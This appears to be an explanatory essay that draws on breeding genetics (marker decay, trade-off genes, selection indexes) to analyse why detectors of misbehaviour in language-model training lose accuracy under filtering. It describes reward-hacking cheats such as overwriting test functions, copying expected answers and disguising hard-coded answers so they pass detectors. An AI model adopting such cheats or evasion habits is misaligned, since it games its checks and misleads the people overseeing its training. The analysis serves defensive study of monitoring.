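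Jannink simulated this with genetic data from 192 lines of barley. He treated 100 of the markers as genes and hid them from the prediction method. In each cycle, the simulated breeder chose the best 20 of 200 candidates. Markers close to the genes stopped varying, so the nearest marker that still varied was further from the gene, and recombination weakened its association with the gene faster. Associations began to weaken after about the eighth season. Gains levelled off after about 12 cycles, mainly because the population had run out of genetic variation.

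As a remedy, Jannink tested giving extra weight to useful marker versions that were still rare. This kept more markers variable and reduced the loss of useful gene variants. In the main simulations, the final gain was 14–28% higher, with little loss of early gain.

When a detector uses several signs of cheating, filtering should remove the most telling one first, because it affects the score most. If many cheating outputs contain a comment admitting the cheat, a few rounds of filtering might remove nearly all of those outputs. The detector would then catch a smaller share of the remaining cheats, even though they were no better hidden than before. A developer who looked only at the catch rate would mistake this for evasion. Uniformly low scores don't prove good conduct either, because the detector may have reached the limit of what it can measure, as happened with the low-oil maize.

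### Variants that trade one trait against the other

A genetic correlation between two traits combines the effects of many genes. Some variants improve both traits, while others improve one and harm the other. Bohren, Hill and Robertson (1966), in *Some observations on asymmetrical correlated responses to selection*, modelled one gene of each kind, along with two genes that each affect only one trait. The genetic covariance is then

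2q(1 − q) × a × b − 2u(1 − u) × c × d

In the first term, q is the frequency of the variant that improves both traits, and a and b are its effects on the first and second traits. In the second term, u is the frequency of the variant that improves the first trait but worsens the second, and c and d are the sizes of those effects. Each term becomes zero once its variant is fixed.

Bohren and colleagues credit the animal breeder Hazel with the observation that selecting on both traits together must eventually reduce the correlation between them, because the variants that improve both become fixed first. The remaining variants improve one trait at the expense of the other. Selecting on the first trait alone has the same result if the variants that improve both traits affect the first more strongly than the trade-off variants do.

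Suppose the first trait is a clean detector score and the second is good conduct. One variant adds 2 units to the score and 1 to conduct, while the other adds 1 to the score but subtracts 1 from conduct. Both start at a frequency of 50%, and selection on the score spreads each at a rate proportional to its effect on the score.

| Frequency of the variant that helps both | Frequency of the trade-off variant | Average score | Average conduct | Genetic covariance |
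|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | +0.50 |
| 80% | 67% | 1.53 | 0.27 | +0.20 |
| 89% | 74% | 2.06 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 94% | 80% | 2.36 | 0.28 | −0.10 |
| 99% | 90% | 2.75 | 0.18 | −0.13 |
| 100% | 100% | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |

The average score rises throughout. Conduct improves until the covariance reaches zero, then worsens until it is back where it started. This complete reversal depends on the chosen effect sizes. If the first variant added 2 units to conduct instead of 1, conduct would still end above its starting point.

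Predictions based on the genetic correlation can also be wrong from the start. In one of Bohren and colleagues' models, all effects were equal, and the version of the trade-off genes that raised the first trait had a frequency of only 20%. The genetic correlation started slightly positive, at about 0.14, yet nine generations of selection to raise the first trait lowered the second by 0.39 standard deviations. Selecting on the second trait instead raised the first by 0.38. Bohren and colleagues think that the most frequent cause of such mismatches in practice is probably trade-off genes whose versions are not equally common.

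In training, a trade-off variant would be a habit that makes an output look clean but makes its conduct worse, such as wrapping a hard-coded answer in code that resembles a real solution. If few outputs do this, the habit hardly lowers the detector's initial correlation with conduct. But those outputs pass the filter more often than outputs that cheat openly, so filtering can make the habit more common. Unlike range restriction, this is evasion in the ordinary sense, although it requires no intention to evade.

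Correlations can be unpredictable under selection. In *Selection of mice for growth on high and low planes of nutrition*, Falconer selected some lines of mice for growth on a good diet and others for growth on a poor one. In each generation, he raised some mice from every line on the other diet. Bohren and colleagues report that the two estimates of the genetic correlation between growth on the two diets were 0.67 and 0.65 over the first four generations, but 1.25 and −0.02 over generations 5 to 13. A true correlation can't exceed 1, so the later figures mainly show that one fixed correlation no longer explained the responses.

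The other experiment, *Rapid reversal of a potentially constraining genetic covariance*, selected plants to weaken the correlation between flower number and specific leaf area (leaf area per gram). The estimated genetic correlation was 0.64 at the start. After four generations it was −0.96 in one selected line but 0.47 in the other, close to the 0.52 in an unselected control line. Selection can therefore reverse the correlation quickly, but it doesn't do so reliably. The estimates also have large errors.

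Bohren and colleagues conclude that predictions of correlated responses stay valid for much less time than predictions of direct responses. A covariance is often a small difference between positive and negative contributions, so a modest change in either can change it a lot. They recommend re-estimating it every generation. With n genes of each kind instead of one, the mismatch in the early generations is between 1/√n and 1/n times as large. A detector should therefore track conduct for longer if misbehaviour arises from many small tendencies rather than a few tricks.

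### New variation

New mutations can affect the target trait without affecting any marker. Jannink left mutation out of his simulations but notes that a prediction method can't immediately account for a new mutation, because the plants it was trained on didn't have that mutation. Breeders who measure the trait itself can select on the mutation's effect straight away.

If new variation increases the target's inherited variance by a fraction v, and the marker doesn't respond to it, the genetic correlation falls to

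r(new) = r ÷ √(1 + v)

A correlation of 0.6 falls to 0.54 if the new variation is a quarter as large as the old, and to 0.42 if it is equally large.

A detector trained on examples of one cheat, such as redefining the function that tests the code, may not recognise a model that copies the expected answers from a file. With new tools and greater ability, models can cheat in ways that nobody had labelled when the detector was built. The language model that Wong and colleagues used as a judge should be less likely to miss new cheats, because its instructions described reward hacking in general terms.

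This cause could be stronger in models than in livestock. Useful mutations are rare, and a new one takes many generations to become common. In reinforcement learning, a model can discover a cheat that earns a high reward and come to use it often within a single training run.

### Different environments

The correlation a developer measures during training may also be the wrong one for deployment. Breeders faced a similar problem when animals of the same breed often lived in much better conditions on breeding farms than on ordinary ones, and they disagreed about where to select them. *The Problem of Environment and Selection* (Falconer, 1952) proposed treating performance in the two environments as two genetically correlated traits. The correlated response formula then applies, as it did for the pines in the greenhouse and the field, and it implies that selecting in a different environment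 from the one where the animals will live is justified only if doing so greatly increases heritability.

Pig breeding has the same problem. Companies select purebred pigs in clean, tightly controlled herds, but most farmed pigs are crossbreds living in rougher conditions. *The purebred-crossbred correlation in pigs* (Wientjes and Calus, 2017) reviewed estimates of the genetic correlation between purebred and crossbred performance. The average of 201 estimates was 0.63, and half lay between 0.45 and 0.87, according to Wageningen University & Research's *The purebred-crossbred correlation shows that crossbred information is important*.

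The correlation tends to be lower when conditions differ more. In *Daily feed intake patterns of purebred nucleus boars as genetic indicators*, crossbred pigs faced a severe mixture of infections, and the correlations with purebred performance averaged 0.37 for growth and 0.50 for feed intake. *Definition of Environmental Variables and Critical Periods to Evaluate Heat Tolerance* compared the same traits in pigs across a range of weather conditions. The correlation between environments averaged 0.99 for some traits but 0.75 for the most sensitive trait, for which it was as low as −0.27 between some environments. But *Genetics of reproductive performance across Porcine Reproductive and Respiratory Syndrome (PRRS) outbreak* found high correlations between purebred and crossbred sows for most traits.

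Wientjes and Calus identify three components of the purebred–crossbred correlation, and each has a plausible counterpart in training.

- A gene's effect can depend on the animal's other genes. A habit may likewise have different consequences in a larger model or after further fine-tuning.
- A gene's effect can depend on the environment. For a model, the environment includes the prompts, the tools and the opening instruction.
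- People may measure the trait differently in the two places. A developer might define cheating by failed hidden tests in training, but by user complaints after release.

In pigs, the first component appears to matter more than the second, but nobody knows whether this is true of models. The second can clearly be large in models, since a blank opening instruction made Nief and colleagues' student model name wolves far less often.

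A detector's score correlates imperfectly with conduct in training, which in turn correlates imperfectly with conduct in deployment. Suppose the first correlation is 0.6 and the second equals the pig average of 0.63. If the score is related to conduct in deployment only through conduct in training, the combined correlation is 0.6 × 0.63, or about 0.38. Dropping the worst-scoring 10% would then lower a 1% misbehaviour rate in deployment to about 0.91%, compared with the 0.85% predicted for training. Labelling responses to training prompts would not reveal this difference, however many were labelled.

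### Causal markers and associated ones

How long a marker keeps predicting a trait depends partly on why the two were correlated. Some markers are the DNA difference that affects the trait, while others are only located near it. *Extent of Linkage Disequilibrium and Effective Population Size* notes that causal markers have been very difficult to find and even harder to prove causal.

Recombination can't separate a causal marker from its own effect. Misztal and colleagues likewise say that recombination can lower the accuracy of genomic selection unless the causal genes are among the markers. But a causal marker can still become fixed, its effect may differ between environments, and it gives no information about new mutations elsewhere.

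Two traits can also share a cause without either one causing the other, as when one gene affects both. Recombination can't break this kind of link either, but selection can weaken or reverse the overall correlation by fixing the variants that improve both traits. A marker that is merely associated with the trait is vulnerable to recombination and most of the other causes of failure, so it should generally fail first.

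For a misbehaviour detector, the three cases might look like this:

| Link to misbehaviour | Example of what the detector reads | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the misbehaviour itself | Code that overwrites the test function | Misses other ways of cheating |
| Shares a cause with it | Reasoning that considers how to pass the tests without solving the problem | Cheating may continue without the reasoning |
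| Merely associated with it | Apologetic comments or unusually long answers | Any change of style can break the link |

A detector that reliably identifies when a model overwrites the test function should keep tracking that cheat the longest, because the cheat requires that action. However, it catches only that one kind of cheat. A judge that compares the model's claims with the results of its commands may be a better compromise, since it covers many kinds of cheat and checks something closer to the misbehaviour itself.

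Developers can't identify the type of link from the size of the correlation alone. Misztal and colleagues describe a case in which two traits share no genes and have a true genetic correlation of zero, but associations between markers make them appear correlated. In other cases, the apparent and true correlations have opposite signs. Similarly, two misbehaviour detectors might agree because both respond to the same writing style, even if the two kinds of misbehaviour have no common cause.

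A more direct test is to change the suspected sign without changing the conduct. If a cheating solution gets a clean score after its comments are rewritten, the detector was relying on the comments. The opposite test is to replace the cheat with an honest solution and keep the comments.

### Which causes carry over to models

The table below lists the causes by how well they carry over from breeding to models, best first. This order is a judgement based on how much biology each cause requires, since no experiment has compared them in models. Range restriction and the Bulmer effect have separate rows because only the Bulmer effect depends on inheritance.

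| Cause | What it requires | What a developer would see |
|---|---|---|
| Range restriction | Only that the filter narrows the range of scores | Low correlation among kept outputs, normal correlation before filtering |
| Fixation | Scores, or the signs behind them, that stop varying | Nearly identical scores for outputs that still differ in conduct |
| Different environments | Conduct that depends on the prompt or setting | Good tracking on training prompts, poor tracking in deployment |
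| New variation | New kinds of misbehaviour | Misses concentrated in kinds that the detector's builders never labelled |
| Trade-offs | Habits that improve the score but worsen conduct, and that training can spread | More cheats with clean scores in each new model's unfiltered outputs |
| Bulmer effect | Training that passes on associations found in the kept outputs | A limited fall in correlation on unfiltered outputs, which then levels off |
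| Recombination | Signs that can separate from conduct without selection | Worse tracking even in models trained without the filter |

The first two are statistical facts that apply to any set of scored outputs. Falconer's treatment of environments also doesn't depend on genes, because it uses only correlations that a developer could measure. New variation certainly occurs in models, but they have no equivalent of a mutation rate for predicting it.

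Trade-offs rank lower because the equations assume separate variants that spread at known rates. But all of a model's outputs come from one set of weights, and training may strengthen or weaken several habits together. The Bulmer effect's limit of 0.47 likewise depends on how animals reshuffle their genes. Recombination comes last because its formula needs a value of c, which training doesn't have.

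A cause that carries over less exactly from breeding theory can still do more harm. Most of these causes make further filtering less effective, but trade-offs or a negative correlation between conduct in training and in deployment can make it counterproductive.

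## How long did markers stay useful in real breeding programmes?

Theory gives several reasons why a marker can stop tracking a trait, but it doesn't predict how long that takes. Breeders have selected on molecular markers since the 1980s, and their experience gives some idea of how many generations a marker stays useful and for which traits.

Some of this evidence comes from real animals and crops, and some from computer simulations. In a simulation, the researcher knows every individual's true genetic value, so accuracy is easy to measure. Nobody knows the true values in field data, so researchers estimate accuracy from measurements of the trait. Vieira, Nogueira and Fritsche-Neto (2025), in *Optimizing the selection of quantitative traits in plant breeding using simulation*, warn that simulated accuracies are often higher than real ones, partly because simulated markers contain no errors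 and simulated genes don't interact.

### When markers should beat direct selection

*Marker Assisted Selection and Genomic Selection* (Lübberstedt, Beavis and Suza) dates marker-assisted selection to 1980, when Tanksley and Rick used protein variants as markers to move a trait from an exotic tomato into cultivated ones. *Efficiency of Marker-Assisted Selection in the Improvement of Quantitative Traits* (Lande and Thompson, 1990) worked out the theory for traits that vary by degree.

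In marker-assisted selection, the breeder chooses parents by a few markers associated with the target trait. In Lande and Thompson's method, the breeder first measures the trait in a sample of individuals, reads their markers, and uses regression to estimate how much each marker adds to the trait. An individual's molecular score is the sum of these effects for the markers it carries. The breeder can select on the score alone or combine it with a measurement of the trait.

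Let p be the share of the trait's inherited variance that the score captures. The accuracy of the score is then √p, while the accuracy of measuring the trait itself is h, the square root of its heritability. At equal selection intensity,

response to markers alone ÷ response to direct selection = √(p ÷ h²)

Markers alone therefore win when p is greater than the heritability. If the breeder combines the score with a measurement of the trait, the ratio becomes

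√[p ÷ h² + (1 − p)² ÷ (1 − h²p)]

The second term comes from the measurement, which adds information about the inherited variance that the markers miss. The table gives both ratios for a few values.

| Heritability of the trait | Inherited variance captured by markers | Markers alone | Markers and measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% | 1.58 | 1.75 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 2.24 | 2.29 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.71 | 1.07 |
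| 0.5 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.15 |

Markers help most when the trait itself is a poor guide to what offspring will inherit. In filtering, a detector with a perfectly repeatable score and a genetic correlation of 0.6 with conduct accounts for 36% of the inherited variance in conduct. At equal selection intensity, selecting on that score would work better than selecting on perfectly observed conduct only if the heritability of conduct were below 0.36.

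Dekkers (2004) draws the same conclusion about low heritability, but adds that the theory covers a single generation and assumes the breeder knows the effects without error. Both conditions caused problems for breeders.

### Fading gains and overestimated effects

Gimelfarb and Lande's *Simulation of marker assisted selection in hybrid populations* (1994) examined the method in simulated populations that descend from a cross between two different lines. Such a cross creates strong associations between markers and genes, because the offspring inherit long stretches of DNA from each line. But these associations weaken as the generations pass. *Marker assisted selection for genetic improvement of animal populations when a single QTL is marked* is careful to say that breeders can exploit them "at least in the early generations". (A QTL, or quantitative trait locus, is a place in the DNA that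 affects a trait of this kind.)

In simulations that Vieira and colleagues reviewed, the early gains from markers shrank after three to five cycles of selection. Hospital and colleagues found in 1997, also by simulation, that markers gave faster progress at first but direct selection did better in the long run. Selection on markers had quickly fixed the genes with large effects, at the expense of those with small effects.

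The field record for complex traits was disappointing too. In 2008, the plant breeder Rex Bernardo reviewed two decades of work and concluded that researchers had reported many associations between markers and traits, but breeders had used few of them to produce new varieties. Platten, Cobb and Zantua (2019), in *Criteria for evaluating molecular markers*, attributed much of this to unreliable markers. Researchers usually report how well a marker works in the population where they found it, and very few check it in other breeding lines. In those lines, a plant may have the marker without the useful gene. Developers could make the same mistake if they tested a detector only on outputs from the model they built it for.

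Breeders also overestimated what their markers could do. A breeder might test hundreds of markers in a small population and keep those whose estimated effects pass a strict threshold. Each estimate is the true effect plus a random error, so a marker with a small true effect can pass only if a large error inflates its estimate. The effects of the markers that pass therefore tend to be overestimated. Geneticists call this the Beavis effect, after William Beavis, who demonstrated it in simulations in the 1990s. The estimated effects of the detected genes were far too large with 100 measured offspring, but close to the truth with 1,000.

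The size of the error depends on the size of the true effect. The next table assumes normally distributed errors and a threshold of three standard errors.

| True effect (standard errors) | Chance of passing | Average estimate among those that pass | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3.4 | 3.4 times |
| 2 | 16% | 3.5 | 1.8 times |
| 3 | 50% | 3.8 | 1.3 times |
| 5 | 98% | 5.1 | 1.01 times |

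The first three markers have very different true effects but similar estimates. The variance a marker captures depends on the square of its effect, so overestimating effects by a factor of 1.8 inflates p, the share of inherited variance that markers capture, about threefold. Suppose a breeder believes that p is 50% for a trait with a heritability of 0.3. Lande and Thompson's theory then predicts that selection on markers alone will do 1.29 times as well as direct selection. If p is actually 17%, it will do only 0.75 times as well.

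A developer who tries many probes on a small set of labelled outputs and keeps the best one faces the same problem. That probe's measured accuracy will probably be too high, and a fresh set of labelled outputs would give a fairer estimate.

### Successes with single large genes

Markers worked much better when one gene had a large effect. Most rice plants die if floodwater covers them for more than about a week, but some traditional varieties can survive about two weeks, largely because of a stretch of DNA called Sub1. Breeders at the International Rice Research Institute and partner organisations used markers to move Sub1 into popular varieties. One of these, Swarna-Sub1, reached Indian farmers in 2009.

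The method is called marker-assisted backcrossing. The breeder crosses a flood-tolerant plant with the popular variety, then crosses the offspring back to the popular variety for several generations. In each generation, the breeder keeps only plants with the markers for Sub1. Markers elsewhere in the DNA help the breeder choose plants that have already lost most of the tolerant parent's other genes.

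Markers suited this task because the effect of Sub1 was so large that overestimating it hardly mattered, and because the markers had to stay reliable for only a few generations. If a marker and a gene are separated 1% of the time in each generation, a breeder who relies on that marker for three backcrosses has a 97% chance of keeping the gene. With one such marker on each side of the gene, the risk of losing it unnoticed falls to about one in 10,000 per generation, because the DNA would have to recombine on both sides at once. Breeders can also test the finished variety by flooding it.

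*Genome Mapping and Molecular Breeding of Tomato* explains that markers also let breeders select disease-resistant plants even where the disease is absent.

A detector for one known cheat has some of the same advantages. But the rice breeders only had to add one useful variant, while a developer who wants an honest model has to remove every common way of cheating.

### From a few markers to thousands

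Genomic selection uses thousands of markers, spread across all of an animal's DNA, to predict its genetic value. No marker has to pass a threshold, which greatly reduces the Beavis effect. The breeder estimates the effects of all the markers together in a training population, whose members have both marker readings and trait measurements. The breeder then uses the resulting formula to predict the genetic value of young animals that have no trait measurements.

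#### Simulations

*Persistence of Genomic Estimated Breeding Values and Impact of Missing Records* (Hollifield, 2021) describes an early simulation by Meuwissen and colleagues (2001), in which the accuracy of marker-based predictions fell only from 0.84 to 0.72 over five generations without new measurements. Some breeders hoped to measure an expensive trait once and then rely on markers. But the simulation included no selection, and a few major genes explained the trait.

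In Muir's 2007 simulation of small populations under strong selection, the accuracy of marker-based predictions fell much faster than it did under random mating. *Persistence of accuracy of genomic estimated breeding values over generations in layer chickens* (Wolc, Arango and colleagues, 2011) reports that Muir also found that predictions from family records could eventually become more accurate than those from markers. Developers who test a detector over several versions of a model without filtering on its scores may therefore overestimate how long it will stay accurate once they start filtering.

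Sonesson and Meuwissen (2009), in *Testing strategies for genomic selection in aquaculture breeding programs*, simulated fish breeding with 100 families. For traits such as disease resistance, breeders test the brothers and sisters of the fish they want to breed from. Sonesson and Meuwissen varied how often the breeder ran these tests.

| When the breeder tested siblings | Total gain by generation 5 (standard deviations of original genetic value) |
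|---|---|
| Every generation | 6.35 |
| First three generations only | 5.82 |
| Every second generation | 5.66 |
| First generation only | 3.69 |

Accuracy in generation 5 was 0.823 with tests in every generation, but 0.304 with a test in the first generation only. Most of the loss came in the first generation after testing stopped. The predictions had relied partly on family resemblance, which fades quickly as new families form, and partly on lasting associations between markers and genes.

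When testing continued, accuracy was very similar whether the breeder chose parents by prediction or at random. The rapid decline Muir reported is therefore not inevitable, but avoiding it required new measurements in every generation.

Jannink's barley simulation shows that new measurements may not be enough to sustain gains from markers, because better predictions can't recover useful variants that the population has already lost. The simulated breeder could select on markers every season, while direct selection took two seasons per cycle, so markers gave faster gains at first. The breeder also added new measurements to the training population every other season, but gains from markers still levelled off, and by season 20 direct selection was making faster progress.

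The loss of gain from never updating the training data also varies between populations. Viana, da Silva and Lopes (2025), in *Efficiency of Recurrent Genomic Selection in Panmictic Populations*, simulated seven cycles of selection for feed efficiency in chickens. Relying on the original training data reduced the total gain by 9% in a population with strong associations between markers and genes, but by 55% in one with weak associations.

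#### Field data

Wolc and colleagues provided some of the first field data on how long genomic predictions stay accurate. They used 23,356 markers to predict 16 traits, including egg weight and shell colour, in a commercial line of laying hens. Predictions trained on the earliest data had an average accuracy of 0.43 in the next generation and 0.33 in the one after that. Adding one more generation of training data raised the second figure to 0.49.

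The predictions from markers thus kept 77% of their accuracy after one further generation. Theory gives 71% for predictions based only on family records, because the genetic relationship between a bird and its descendants halves with each generation. After more than three generations, predictions from family records were practically useless for some traits, while those from markers still had substantial accuracy after five.

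Hollifield studied a commercial pig population over nine generations. She trained prediction models on the earlier generations and tested them on later ones, using a growth trait and a fitness trait related to the number of offspring. She repeated this with training data that ended at generation 4, 5, 6 or 7.

| | Growth | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Heritability | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Measurements | about 162,000 | about 28,000 |
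| Average accuracy in the first generation after training | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Average loss between that generation and generation 9 | 0.13 (19%) | 0.19 (41%) |
| Accuracy in generation 5 after training on generations 1–4 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Accuracy in generation 9 after the same training | 0.42 | 0.22 |

The losses of 19% and 41% cover one to four generations, depending on where the training data ended, although they are sometimes quoted as losses over nine.

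The predicted differences between animals also became too large. For the fitness trait in generation 9, a one-unit difference between two early predictions corresponded to a difference of only 0.21 units once all the data were available. For growth, it corresponded to 0.66 units.

Breeders had selected strongly for growth throughout, but only indirectly for fitness. If selection on a trait were the main cause of declining accuracy, accuracy should have fallen more for growth than for fitness. Growth's higher heritability and larger number of measurements seem to have mattered more than selection in this population. Hollifield also cites Holstein dairy cattle, for which breeders have far more data. Reliability, the square of accuracy, was 90% as high two generations after training as one generation after, so accuracy fell by only about 5%.

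The studies above measured how accurate the predictions remained, not how much the animals improved. In *Response and inbreeding from a genomic selection experiment in layer chickens*, Wolc, Zhao and colleagues (2015) split a line of hens in two and bred one half by conventional methods and the other by genomic selection, with new training data in every generation. After three years, the genomic half was better on most of the 16 traits under selection.

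That experiment is good evidence that markers can work for complex traits outside a simulation. But the genomic half had four generations of selection while the other half had two, because its breeders didn't have to wait for the hens to finish a laying period. The comparison can't show how much of the advantage came from more accurate selection and how much from faster selection. The genomic half also had more inbreeding per year than the researchers had planned.

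### Genetic correlations that changed

Commercial populations also offer evidence on whether genetic correlations between traits stay constant. *Changes in genetic parameters for fitness and growth traits in pigs under genomic selection* (Hidalgo, Tsuruta and colleagues, 2020) estimated these correlations for a pig line in successive periods of three or four years. The breeders wanted both faster growth and more offspring.

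| | 2009–2011 | 2015–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Heritability of growth | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Genetic correlation between growth and number of offspring | −0.31 | −0.58 |
| Genetic correlation between growth and one measure of litter survival | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The genetic correlation between growth and number of offspring became more negative, so the two desired traits conflicted more, as theory predicts when breeders select on both. A genetic correlation is the covariance of the inherited parts of two traits divided by the product of their standard deviations. The covariance here was stable, and most of the change came from a fall in the inherited variance of growth, which made the divisor smaller.

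Even so, the pigs kept improving at about the same rate. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that better predictions made up for the lost variation. A developer who saw a model improve steadily might likewise miss that safety and usefulness were becoming harder to improve together.

It's less certain that genomic selection caused the change. The breeders adopted it in earnest only around 2014, and there was no comparable line bred without it. Misztal and Gowane (2025), in *Estimation of heritabilities and genetic correlations by time slices*, report that studies from before genomic selection found only slow changes, while later ones found rapid changes in pigs and broiler chickens.

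But genetic correlations could change a great deal without genomic selection. Hidalgo and colleagues note that in Australian Holsteins the genetic correlation between milk yield and survival fell from 0.45 in 1993–1994 to −0.15 in 2009–2010, a period mostly before genomic selection. Changes in how farmers managed their herds may have contributed.

A marker can also change its meaning because the population has improved. Misztal and Gowane give thinness in dairy cows as an example. When cows gave less milk, a fat cow had put energy into fat instead of milk, and thin cows tended to have longer productive lives. Once cows gave much more milk, they needed fat reserves to get through the months of high production, and the genetic correlation between thinness and productive life became negative. Unusually long written reasoning might similarly indicate different things in a weak model and a more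 capable one.

Breeders now have a faster way to follow such changes. Misztal and Gowane estimate a genetic correlation from how well predictions for one trait match measurements of another:

genetic correlation = correlation(measured trait 1, predicted trait 2) ÷ (h of trait 1 × accuracy for trait 2)

If the first trait has a heritability of 0.25 and the predictions for the second have an accuracy of 0.5, measuring 1,600 animals gives a standard error of about 0.10. Even a fairly large change between generations could therefore go unnoticed. Gowane, Hidalgo and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic parameters via predictivity in large populations under strong genomic selection*, tested the method on simulated populations with up to 100,000 animals per generation, and its estimates stayed close to the true values. Because both simulations had a changing correlation built in, they show that the method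 can detect such a change, but they don't show how fast real correlations change.

### Which markers lasted

Markers stayed useful longest for traits with a few large causes. Wolc and colleagues estimated how many markers affected each trait in their hens. After five generations without retraining, the average accuracy was 0.52 for the four traits that seemed to involve the fewest genes and 0.23 for the four that seemed to involve the most. Part of this gap existed from the start, and the evidence that accuracy declined at different rates was borderline. But in the simulations that Vieira and colleagues reviewed, marker-assisted selection also worked best for traits with few genes.

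High heritability also helped, in both the hens and the pigs. This is awkward for breeders, because in Lande and Thompson's theory markers are most valuable when heritability is low. When heritability is low, each measurement of a trait contains little information about what an animal will pass on, so breeders need far more measurements to estimate the markers' effects well. Developers may have the same difficulty, because they most want a detector for misbehaviour that is hard to observe, and reliable labels for that misbehaviour are scarce.

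Markers close to the causal genes also lost less accuracy. When the breeder in Sonesson and Meuwissen's simulation stopped testing, accuracy fell by 51% with 1,000 markers but by 35% with 10,000, because with more markers each gene was closer to its nearest one.

Including the causal variants themselves can help further, depending on how the prediction method uses them. Yang, Calus and colleagues (2025) tested this in simulated livestock in *Incorporating information of causal variants in genomic prediction using GBLUP or machine learning models*. Accuracy rose from 0.76 to about 0.83 when their method treated the causal variants as a separate group, but by less than 0.01 when it mixed them in with tens of thousands of ordinary markers. They tested only the generation immediately after training, so the study doesn't show how long the gain lasts. The result suggests that adding a direct check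 for cheating to a detector built from many weak signs will achieve little unless the developer gives that check much more weight.

A detector for a specific reward hack can meet all three conditions if the hack depends on one recognisable action, occurs consistently enough to label, and leaves direct evidence in the transcript. A general tendency to mislead users probably has many small causes and depends heavily on the prompt, which makes it more like fertility in pigs than flood tolerance in rice.

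## Is it better to discard flagged outputs or to penalise them?

In the most direct comparison so far, penalising flagged outputs reduced cheating more than discarding them, but it also reduced coding skill slightly more. Animal breeders face a similar choice between rejecting every animal that falls below a standard and combining each animal's traits into one score, so that a strength can make up for a weakness. The theory behind that choice explains how a penalty can be too weak to help, but it explains much less about what happens when a model learns which misbehaviour the detector misses.

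### Culling levels and selection indexes

Breeders usually want to improve more than one trait. *A further examination of the relative efficiency of three methods of selection* (Young, 1961) describes three ways to do this. In tandem selection, the breeder works on one trait for a number of generations and then moves to the next. With independent culling levels, the breeder sets a minimum for each trait and discards any individual that falls below one, however good its other traits are, as Iowa State University's plant-breeding textbook explains. In index selection, the breeder multiplies each of an individual's measurements by a weight, adds up the results, and keeps the individuals with the highest totals.

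Discarding flagged outputs sets what breeders call a culling level on the detector score, so a flagged output is rejected however high its task reward. A penalty works more like a selection index, because a high task reward can make up for a flag.

Hazel and Lush compared the three methods in 1942. An index with the right weights always gives at least as much expected gain as culling levels. Culling discards an animal that narrowly fails on one trait even if it excels on another, and it keeps one that barely passes on both. The difference in gain depends on how much the breeder discards. For two uncorrelated traits that are equally valuable and equally heritable, an index gives about 10% more total gain than two equal culling levels if the breeder keeps only the best 10% of individuals. If the breeder discards only the worst 10%, as a mild filter does, the index gives about 24% more.

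These figures are for a single generation, but the two methods gave equivalent gains in the long-term comparison of plant selection described earlier. Culling levels also have practical advantages. They need no weights, and a breeder can apply them in stages, rejecting a calf for a visible fault before paying to record its milk. A developer can likewise start with a detector that uses few resources and run the more demanding tests only on the outputs that pass.

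### Choosing the weights

Hazel worked out the best weights in 1943. The calculation needs three things:

- **a** lists how much the breeder values one unit of improvement in each goal trait.
- **P** contains the variances and covariances of the measurements.
- **G** contains the covariances between the inherited parts of the measurements and the inherited parts of the goal traits.

The breeder wants the index to be as close as possible to an individual's overall inherited merit, which is the sum of its goal traits weighted by **a**. The average squared gap between the two is smallest when the index and the merit have the same covariance with every measurement. If **b** is the list of index weights, the index's covariances are **Pb** and the merit's are **Ga**. Setting them equal gives

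**Pb** = **Ga**, so **b** = **P**⁻¹**Ga**

Suppose a developer wants outputs that are useful and well behaved, and measures them with a task score and a detector score (higher meaning cleaner). As in the running example, every heritability is 0.5, and the genetic correlation between detector score and conduct is 0.6. Cheats that pass the tests get high task scores, so assume the task score has a genetic correlation of −0.4 with conduct and −0.2 with the detector score. The observed correlation between the two scores is also −0.2. With all traits in standard deviations, each genetic covariance is half the corresponding genetic correlation.

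If the developer values conduct twice as much as usefulness, **a** is (1, 2). The first entry of **Ga** is 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.1, and the second is −0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.5. The weights must therefore satisfy

b₁ − 0.2b₂ = 0.1
−0.2b₁ + b₂ = 0.5

which gives 0.21 for the task score and 0.54 for the detector score. The table shows one round of selection for this and other values. It assumes that the developer keeps the best 38% of outputs, which gives a selection intensity of 1, and that misbehaviour starts at 1%.

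| Value of conduct relative to usefulness | Weight on task score | Weight on detector score | Change in usefulness | Change in conduct | New rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | +0.50 | −0.20 | 1.7% |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | +0.37 | +0.03 | 0.93% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.54 | +0.09 | +0.22 | 0.54% |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.81 | −0.06 | +0.29 | 0.45% |

Selecting on the detector score alone, as a filter does, would improve conduct by 0.30 but reduce usefulness by 0.10.

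Conduct gets worse in the first row, as it would for any relative value below about 0.9. The developer would then give some credit for a clean score, but the effect of selecting on the task score would outweigh it. Misbehaviour can therefore grow even if the developer applies a penalty in every round.

The quality of the detector matters as much as the developer's priorities. If the detector's genetic correlation with conduct were 0.3 instead of 0.6, a developer who valued conduct twice as much as usefulness would improve conduct by only 0.02, even with the best possible weights, while usefulness would rise by 0.20. When the detector is poor, the formula shifts selection towards usefulness, which selection can still improve.

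Soubki and colleagues suggest something close to an index for language models. If training turns out to amplify an unwanted trait, developers could subtract λ times the trait's score from the task reward. They didn't test this or specify a value for λ. Hazel's formula would give that value, but it requires the genetic covariances, which nobody has measured for usefulness and misbehaviour in a language model.

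### Milk yield and fertility

Dairy cattle show what happens when an index leaves out a trait that conflicts with the goal. For much of the twentieth century, breeders of Holstein cows in North America selected mainly for milk yield. Yield rose steeply, and cows became harder to get pregnant. Yield and fertility have an unfavourable genetic correlation, partly because a high-yielding cow uses more energy in the first weeks after calving than she can get from feed. Fertility fell as a correlated response, without anyone selecting for infertility, just as conduct falls in the first row of the table.

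In 2003, the United States began publishing genetic evaluations for the pregnancy rate of a bull's daughters and added that trait to its main selection index. The genetic decline in fertility stopped and later partly reversed, while milk yield kept rising. Norwegian breeders had added fertility to their index in the early 1970s, and their cattle largely avoided the decline.

The index was only one cause of the American recovery. Breeders had already been selecting for longer productive life, which favours fertile cows, since the 1990s. Farmers also improved the timing of insemination, and genomic selection arrived a few years later.

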